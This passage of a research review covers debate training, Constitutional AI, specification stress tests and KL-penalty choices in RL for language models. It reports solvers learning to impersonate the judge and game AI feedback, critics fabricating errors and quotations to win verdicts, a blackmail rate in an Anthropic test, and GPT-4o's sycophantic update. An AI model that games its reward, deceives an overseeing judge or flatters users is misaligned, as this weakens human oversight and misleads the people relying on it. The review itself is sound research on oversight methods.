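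In the pairings where debate helped, the critic's opening statement accounted for all the improvement, and verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. In the PSPACE theorem, by contrast, each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. Rebuttals may have added nothing in these experiments because the critics named a specific error at once, which left nothing to break down further.

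### Training a solver and a critic

An untrained debater has had no chance to learn a judge's weaknesses. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first success, on questions about texts hidden from the judge. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training a model to win debates improves the answers it gives on its own.

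Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style maths problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which sees the solution and argues that it is wrong. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether the final answer is correct. If it judges the answer correct six times, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two roles share one set of weights, so every update changes both.

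The judge can solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The solver starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so a weaker model supervises a stronger one for most of the run. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly to give an approximate upper limit. In the plain AI feedback baseline, the judge reads the solution without a critique.

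| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (AI feedback) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Checking against known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between AI feedback and verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but concede that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

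They consider what happened after the peak more important. With AI feedback alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the same over-optimisation that occurs with learned reward models. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who trains on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so staying near the peak matters more than two extra points.

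### How the judge held up

To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and c and d are the numbers of each that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.69. If the solver then learns to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct and 24 incorrect solutions, the judge's accuracy falls only from 87% to 74%, but its MCC falls to 0.29.

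In the baseline, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

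Slower training may explain some of this stability. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep the two roles balanced, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly might also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

Solvers seem to learn to exploit the judge more easily than they learn maths. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a solver rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller for a solver rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest the judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, so a trick learned on a few of them works on the rest, whereas much of maths has to be learned problem by problem.

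### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues capped the critic's length, at 50 to 150 words depending on the run. In early experiments without a cap, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. No theorem includes a word limit, and a limit can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

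Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two, but rarely a majority.

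Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the known answers, against a fixed solver. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do this fairly well. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. Debate relies on true arguments being persuasive, but being right and having an incentive to be truthful were not enough to convince this judge quickly.

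To test a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then failed sooner, and a single critique gave less protection than with the normal judge. Allowing the solver a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level seen with the normal judge and one critique. This supports the idea that extra turns can compensate for a weaker judge, even though rebuttals made no difference with the normal one. The arguments also got worse, with critics inventing quotations and solvers replying in capital letters with accusations of their own.

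In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. In the runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept fabricating errors and the judge kept accepting them as real, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as before. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal a model has already learned, so this was an easy test of whether debate makes a misaligned system honest.

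### A rival result

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues had a similar design but a less encouraging result. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critics learned to raise spurious objections that the judge accepted, which made its verdicts less reliable. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to Wells and colleagues' easier maths problems, nearly all of which the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve and judge. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The critic had little left to learn about maths, so it could improve mainly by learning to persuade.

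That explanation is plausible, but the critics in Kenton's experiment also overwhelmed the judge on harder problems until they were given a word limit. The two experiments may differ as much in how tightly they restricted the critic as in what the models still had to learn.

Solutions can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose a harsh critic has persuaded the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, the judge's verdict is right less than 28% of the time. But correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average as incorrect ones, so training still favours them. A developer who only wants better solutions might accept such an inaccurate judge, but one who also wants to use the verdicts, for example to decide whether an answer is safe to act on, could not.

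### Whether the critic has to learn too

Self-play takes more compute and makes training less stable, so it matters whether an ordinary critic is enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver always submitted the best-scoring of n solutions and the critic always submitted the most damaging of m critiques.

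On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's scores but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal proofs. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the group suspects that stronger selection of solutions might have made better critics necessary.

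Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in early trials, where a critic that stayed frozen while the solver learned did no better than plain AI feedback. Both results could be right, because choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions can only select tricks the model already uses occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new ones over many updates, and a frozen critic can't learn to expose them.

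### Assumptions without a test

The theorems describe debaters that play optimally or nearly optimally. Kenton and colleagues came closest to checking whether trained players do this by matching solvers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Both sides improved at first, but neither improved consistently after about 40% of the run. The players had apparently stopped learning, but had not necessarily reached optimal play. The critic trained on known answers could recognise mistakes well, yet the reward for ordinary critics levelled off early.

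None of the larger experiments used the recursive structure that gives debate its theoretical power, in which debaters split an answer into ever smaller claims until the judge can settle one. Their debaters wrote free-form arguments about the whole answer. In Kenton's 2026 experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final number was correct. Flawed reasoning can still reach the right number, so a judge that noticed a flaw might have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

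For the same reason, these experiments don't show how often real questions have the stable or low-sensitivity arguments that the newer protocols require. Among these studies, only *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, tests prover-estimator debate end to end. Guan and Hou used it to train language models on long reading tasks, and found misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. None of these studies trained debaters on questions like Barnes's factoring example, where both debaters know that an argument is flawed but neither can find the flaw. A dishonest solver has few places to hide a flaw in a short solution to a maths problem.

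All the results are also averages over questions that researchers chose, whereas the judge in a recursive debate has to be reliable on every claim a debater could steer towards. Experimenters need to know the right answers to measure accuracy, so most of the evidence comes from maths, code, puzzles and stories. On questions about research plans or values, a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

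Finally, the human judges saw only debaters that weren't learning from their verdicts, while the debaters trained on mathematics faced only AI judges. It is therefore unknown whether people remain reliable when a debater has had thousands of attempts to learn what persuades them. The nearest evidence is the 8.6-point shift Liu and colleagues measured, but their debaters used tactics from a list the researchers had drawn up in advance.

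## Tests of whether written principles govern a model's behaviour

In debate, a person or a model standing in for one judges each argument, whereas in Constitutional AI people only write the principles, which a language model applies to every answer. Human judgement therefore reaches the trained model only through those written principles and a model's interpretation of them, and researchers can test what parts of that judgement are lost.

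### The procedure

Anthropic developed the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so the model will assist with almost anything. Suppose a user writes that a flatmate owes them £200 and asks how to get into the flatmate's banking app. The model drafts a list of likely PINs. The training program then picks one of 16 principles at random and prompts the model to criticise its draft against it, for example by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that entering someone's account invades their privacy and is probably a crime. It then revises the answer, declining to help with the app and suggesting a written request or the small claims court.

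The program runs four rounds of critique and revision, drawing a principle at random for each round. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. They mix in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The next stage works like RLHF, except that a model compares the answers for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to the banking question. One declines briefly and mentions the small claims court, and the other adds a paragraph assuring the user that they are a valued person. A feedback model receives both replies and a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. If it gives the brief reply a probability of 0.7, the training label is 0.7. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons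 and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Since each label uses a single principle, the preference model learns roughly an average over all the principles. Suppose 12 of the 16 principles warn against harm in general, and the feedback model gives the effusive reply a 70% chance of being better under each of these. It gives that reply a 20% chance under each of the other four, which warn against preaching. The average is 57.5%, so training favours the effusive reply. The weight of a value therefore depends partly on how many principles express it, and Bai and colleagues mention that many of their principles were quite similar.

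### A chain of substitutions

Constitutional AI approximates an ideal in which a careful person considers and judges every answer. A written text stands in for that person's judgement, a model interprets the text, and a preference model scores answers based on that interpretation. Training then adjusts the behaviour of the model being trained to raise the score.

No theorem covers this whole chain. The theorem about the optimal policy under a KL penalty applies only to the last step, and it concerns only the preference model's score. Small losses can add up along the chain. Suppose that someone applying the text faithfully would pick the same answer as a careful person in 90% of comparisons, that the feedback model agrees with the person applying the text 90% of the time, and that the preference model agrees with the feedback model 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the preference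 model's score matches the careful person's choice in only 75.6% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by favouring answers that score too highly, as when solvers in debate experiments learned to impersonate the judge.

Bai and colleagues didn't claim a guarantee. They wanted to use fewer human labels, state the training goals in a form people could read, change those goals without collecting new labels, and train an assistant that explains its objections instead of evading the question. In crowdworkers' comparisons of 52-billion-parameter models, those trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels. The models trained with AI feedback were also almost never evasive.

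That comparison somewhat favours the new method. The rival model was trained on labels from human workers whose instructions probably led them to reward evasive answers, whereas workers in the final test were told to prefer answers that included an explanation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a better instruction, which human labellers could also have followed.

### From judgement to text

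Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, for research. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise that Anthropic later helped run to gather principles. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One statement called for AI to accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another opposed training it on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The developers filtered out some contradictions, but others remained. For example, a principle of being as helpful as possible often conflicts with principles about safety.

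Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose recording such disagreements by marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Contested provisions would include minority wordings alongside the main one. This would represent people's views more faithfully, but it would also leave more for the model, or whoever deploys it, to decide.

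### From text to reading

He and colleagues tested how consistently models read the same rule. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. They measured disagreement on a conversation by the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

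For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that the answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. If a user asks for a soup recipe, for example, one judge may pass the answer because nothing in it conflicts with humanity's benefit, while another may fail it because it expresses no such desire.

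These figures may overstate the problem for Constitutional AI. The original rules were for choosing the better of two answers, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements that a single answer either meets or doesn't. Two judges could disagree about whether an answer meets a requirement and still agree on which of two answers comes closer. The figures may also understate the problem, because the five judges came from only three developers and may share misreadings that a measure of disagreement can't detect.

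Courts limit this kind of discretion with rules of interpretation, so He and colleagues wrote 12 similar instructions for the judge models. One told them to read the words narrowly, and another told them to read the words broadly, based on their purpose. Without an instruction, the models usually leaned towards the broad reading. On the five most disputed rules, their disagreement was at or near its highest when they had no instruction. But the best instruction varied from rule to rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

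He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five ambiguous rules. They gave a single judge model each of the 12 instructions in turn, and selected wordings on which the resulting verdicts agreed:

| Original requirement, shortened | Revised requirement, shortened | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
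| Respect privacy, property and reputation | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three of these revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something, though most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. For example, a soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, but judges can easily agree that it passes the new rule because it doesn't condone torture. He and colleagues acknowledge the shift in the torture rule, and say that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's writers intended.

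### From reading to critique

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critiques mattered by having models revise their answers without writing critiques first. They scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Small models did better with critiques, but for large ones the difference was barely noticeable. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still usually less harmful than its first drafts.

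A large model may already have been able to write a harmless answer and needed only a request to do so. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a model writes much the same revision without a critique, an auditor can learn little from the critique about why the answer changed. The number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness score, though Bai and colleagues expected a larger set to produce more varied answers.

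Principles that a model wouldn't follow by default make for a stricter test. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, used requirements such as including a postcolonial critique or mentioning a major event in American history. Their method, also called Reflect, involves no training. The model answers with the principles in its prompt, rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and writes a critique and a revision if any rating is below 3. GPT-4.1 then judged how often the answers violated a principle:

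| Model | 12 principles, prompt only | 12 principles, Reflect | 10 principles, prompt only | 10 principles, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Critique and revision can bring answers closer to an unfamiliar text, sometimes very literally. In a conversation about getting a child to do chores, Mistral revised its advice to mention the Great Depression. Bell and colleagues think the judge probably favoured answers that explicitly listed the principles, which would exaggerate the improvement.

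Bell and colleagues also adapted Self-Refine, an earlier method of repeated self-criticism. At first, the model's critiques sometimes drifted from the supplied principles towards values it had probably learned in earlier training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They observed this drift in the adapted method, not in Reflect, and didn't measure how often it happened. After they rewrote the prompts to keep the model to the supplied principles, the adapted method had a violation rate of 1.4% across the 12 principles, lower than Reflect's, but it used more than five times as many tokens.

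Better prompts can therefore reduce the drift, but someone has to notice it first. It would have been difficult to notice in the original Constitutional AI experiments, because a critique based on the model's own idea of harmlessness would look much like one based on a written principle about harm.

### From reward to behaviour

Bell and colleagues next tested whether training could remove the need to include the principles in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 answers that Reflect had revised. Without any principles in the prompt, its average rating rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. DPO on 1,364 pairs of original and revised answers raised the rating only to 1.70. However, the DPO run used a much lower learning rate, so the small gain may reflect the settings more than the method.

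However, when Bell and colleagues ran Reflect on the fine-tuned models, the final answers could be worse than those from an ordinary model. This may be because the fine-tuned models had learned to mention principles by name and copy the structure of compliant answers. Their self-ratings would then miss answers that complied only on the surface.

The same group later trained models to reflect on whatever principles they receive (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*). Each training prompt came with a random selection from 125 principles. The model learned to write a draft, a critique and a final answer in one pass, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. One part of the reward depended on whether a judge preferred the final answer to the draft. A model could increase this part by writing bad drafts, so another part compared the draft with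 the untrained model's answer.

Bell and colleagues tested five models on 16 unseen principles, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with untrained versions that had the same principles in their prompts, and 66.8–86.9% against untrained models that followed the Reflect procedure. The advantage was usually smaller with professional principles for medicine and finance, and in finance Mistral-7B won only 51.5% of comparisons with its untrained version. In a smaller check, a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model in 85.3% of comparisons, while the AI judge preferred it in 91.3%, so the judge may have slightly favoured the trained models.

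The group also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, with its own replication of Constitutional AI. The reflective version of Olmo-3 won the following shares of comparisons:

| Test | Constitutional AI model had the principles in its prompt | Constitutional AI model didn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen general principles | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Finance | 59.0% | 78.8% |
| Medicine | 72.4% | 76.9% |

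Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed set of principles and was never designed to teach it to apply different ones, which is what these tests measured. The results suggest that learning to satisfy one set of principles doesn't teach a model to apply another set well, but they don't show how closely the model followed the principles it was trained on.

The trained models also revised over 90% of their answers, and some of their advantage came from revising more often. When both the trained and the prompted Reflect versions of Olmo-3-7B had revised, the trained one won only 55% of comparisons, too close to 50% to rule out chance. Bell and colleagues also can't rule out that a model writes a plausible critique and then gives an answer that doesn't depend on it.

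When the researchers supplied harmful principles instead, trained and untrained models complied with harmful requests only 0.2–0.4% of the time. This is good for safety, but it also shows that earlier training can override the written principles, so a model that behaves well under good principles might have behaved much the same without them.

### Stress tests of a specification

Conflicts between principles make it easier to see which ones guide a model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user has 30 minutes before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to weigh following the instruction against giving sound business advice.

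Twelve models answered the requests, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of two values. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value, using the larger of the two results. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Zhang and colleagues then examined five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model specification, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Three AI judges read the whole document and voted on each answer. For 1,000 requests from each group, the results were:

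| Requests | All five models complied | All five failed or were ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Random value conflicts | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed or were ambiguous on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When models give very different answers and none complies, the specification may not allow a compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues found direct contradictions between principles in these cases. They also found cases where very different answers all complied, so the specification gave no guidance on which was best.

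Disagreement between the models doesn't prove that the text is at fault, because the five models differed in size and training, and a smaller model may apply a clear rule badly. The judges disagreed too. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the failure rate would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%, so the measured rate depends heavily on who reads the specification. It is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers designed every request to create a conflict.

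### Rule lists and explained reasons

A developer can respond to such conflicts by writing more precise rules or by explaining the purpose behind them. Anthropic has moved towards explanation, replacing a simple list of principles with a long document in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The document, *Claude's Constitution*, keeps a few absolute prohibitions but mostly sets out considerations for the model to weigh. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself, and to act well in situations that no rule anticipated.

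In its announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic predicts that training is more likely to produce good values if the constitution explains the intentions and reasons behind it. Anthropic also concedes that the model's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. Reasons could settle some of the ambiguity that He and colleagues found, because a judge who knows a rule's purpose can tell whether it applies to a soup recipe. But explaining reasons also makes the document longer, which adds passages that can conflict.

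The most relevant experiments vary the training data, not the length of the constitution. Anthropic found that some training reduced misbehaviour in the tests it targeted but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. The company considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient. Training Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective, as was training it on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AI systems.

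According to a summary of Anthropic's research post *Teaching Claude Why*, training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas improved behaviour as much as training on 84 million tokens of artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The summary also reports that constitutional documents combined with fiction reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%.

These materials looked nothing like the tests, so the model can't have passed simply by recognising familiar prompts. The improvement is therefore better evidence of a general change than a gain from training on similar scenarios would be. But the blackmail figure reflects training on both documents and stories, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explaining reasons. To isolate that effect, a developer could train two copies of the same model on constitutions with identical rules, one that includes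 reasons and one that has the same amount of neutral text instead.

### Recovering principles from preferences

If a text governs behaviour, it should in principle be possible to infer the text from choices. The Inverse Constitutional AI method attempts this with human preference data. A language model suggests principles that might explain people's choices between answers, and the method keeps those that best predict the choices across the dataset.

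Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, explain why inferring a principle from an annotator's choices can go wrong. In one of their examples, a user complains about having "a flurk in my glooben". Both answers ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. Someone who saw only the choice might infer a preference for detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive. If the longer answer in every pair is also the more courteous one, a principle about detail and a principle about courtesy will predict the same choices, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them.

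Lists of recovered principles also tend to omit whatever the models already do well. If neither answer in a pair is abusive, the choice between them can't show whether a rule against abuse has any influence. Rules about dangers that seldom come up in ordinary conversations are missing too. A principle's absence from a recovered list is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't influence the model.

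Bell and colleagues' alternative builds a constitution from annotators' written reasons and people's general statements about how AI should behave. Survey participants strongly preferred it to the constitution inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on benchmarks, so benchmark scores may not show which constitution a model was trained on. However, the model trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

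This experiment recovered principles from people's choices, so it tests how well a text captures human judgement. Testing whether the text then governs a model's behaviour would require training a model on a known constitution and having people who haven't seen it try to reconstruct it from the model's choices. Those choices would need to include conflicts between principles, or the same ambiguity would arise.

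### What a readable text allows

Defenders of written constitutions reply that a text is useful even without a guarantee that the model will follow it, because people can inspect and correct it. Beltoft and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which leaves the values implicit in preference data. A reader can object to a written principle but cannot work out what values tens of thousands of labels imply. Beltoft and colleagues openly assume that training a model to follow written principles works.

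Being able to revise the text also matters because norms change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose personal assistants learned their values. Strong alignment that didn't adapt slowed people's adjustment to new conditions. The simulation didn't include a constitution, but a text that nobody updates could have a similar effect.

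There is some evidence that developers can correct a model's behaviour by revising its written principles. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their models harsh, or led them to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve, although they judged this only by reading samples. The stress tests of OpenAI's specification also identified particular principles that need clarifying, which wouldn't be possible with a set of preference labels.

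However, editing a principle corrects the model only if the feedback model interprets the edit as intended, its preference scores reflect the edit, and training on those scores changes the model's behaviour. A developer can check this by changing one principle, retraining, and comparing the model's behaviour on cases that the principle covers and cases that it doesn't. As with retraining tests of influence estimates, it would take several runs to separate the effect of the edit from chance. Without such a check, an auditor's approval of the principles covers only the developer's stated intentions.

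## What released systems show

The surest way to learn what a change did to a model is to retrain the model with and without it, but only the developer can do that with a commercial model. Everyone else has to learn from how the model behaves in use. Those conditions are real, with users, working tools and sometimes victims, but there is usually no control, meaning a model trained the same way except for one relaxation.

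Developers also keep parts of their training secret. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that OpenAI and DeepSeek left key details out of their accounts of the reasoning models o1 and R1. The team's first attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results scored 30% on AIME, against DeepSeek's 47%. Published training methods may therefore differ from those the largest companies use.

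### Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Since 2025 several groups have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason at length. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models without it on maths and reasoning problems, giving a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's version of the same base model had scored 47.0% after ten times as many training steps.

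Those two recipes differ in more than the penalty, so Hu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways, with a KL penalty in the reward, in the loss, or in neither. Training was most stable and scores were highest without the penalty. Their other objections to the penalty are also practical, namely that it slows training, uses compute and gives developers another setting to tune. The tests measured reasoning and knowledge, so they don't show how the penalty affects honesty or safety.

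*DAPO* gives a different reason for removing the penalty. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns long reasoning has to move a long way, so the paper considers the restriction unnecessary. It adds its other changes one at a time and reports how much each one helps, but it does not report the effect of removing the penalty.

*DAPO* does keep a limit on each update, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% between one batch of answers and the next. This slows drift, but drift can still accumulate, and twenty batches at the limit would make a token about 140 times as likely.

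Later recipes also omit the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in leaving it out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026) prints a training objective with a KL term, but its list of settings gives β as 0. Someone who read only the formula would wrongly conclude that the theorem about the optimal policy applied to this model.

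*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead keeps the penalty and corrects the k3 estimator, multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that wrote the answer. This ratio changes with the policy, so differentiating the product restores the part of the gradient that GRPO's original penalty left out. The developers also found that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths.

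Dropping the penalty can also make training unstable. In the small experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. But that term measured distance from the policy that had produced the latest answers, so it steadied training but didn't tie the model to any trusted behaviour. Hu and colleagues may not have needed such a term because they made only one policy update per batch of fresh answers.

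### What a verified reward replaces

The original argument for the penalty, that a policy will exploit a reward model's mistakes, doesn't apply when a program checks answers against known solutions. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly justifies using only programmatic checks on the grounds that noise from a reward model could otherwise dominate training.

Reward hacking remains a problem where the reward still comes from a model, and the penalty may do little to prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an AI judge, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0 and to four values up to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. Gao and colleagues had found much the same with simulated rewards.

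Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave out the penalty even though their reward is learned. They assume that the total error in each prompt's scores is limited, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy. In practice, this adds a small bonus to the reward. The resulting policy's score from a separate gold-standard model peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO.

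Even with a perfect answer checker, the KL penalty affects which correct solutions the policy favors. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when answers are either valid or invalid, the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches the base model's distribution over valid answers as β shrinks to zero. Suppose a base model solves a problem 25% of the time, 20% with readable working and 5% with unreadable working. The optimal policy then approaches 80% readable and 20% unreadable solutions, the same four-to-one ratio as in the base model. Without the penalty, every mixture of correct solutions earns the maximum reward, including one that is always unreadable.

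The same formula also caps risk. In this example, no answer can become more than four times as likely as it was under the base model, because the policy at most divides each valid answer's probability by 0.25. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the cap is 1/p. This cap resembles the quantilizer's guarantee and covers any harm that the checker ignores. It is weakest on the hardest problems, because a base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a cap of 10,000. It also assumes that training finds the optimum under the intended penalty.

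A verified reward therefore avoids the problem of reward-model errors, but only for the property that the program verifies. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their rule couldn't grade them reliably, and most of what people want from an assistant is harder to grade than a proof.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

When no program can check an answer, one signal developers use is user approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

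OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes such as those to memory and data freshness, weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

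Changing the weights is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores 0.06 higher overall. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.08 higher, although neither signal has become less accurate.

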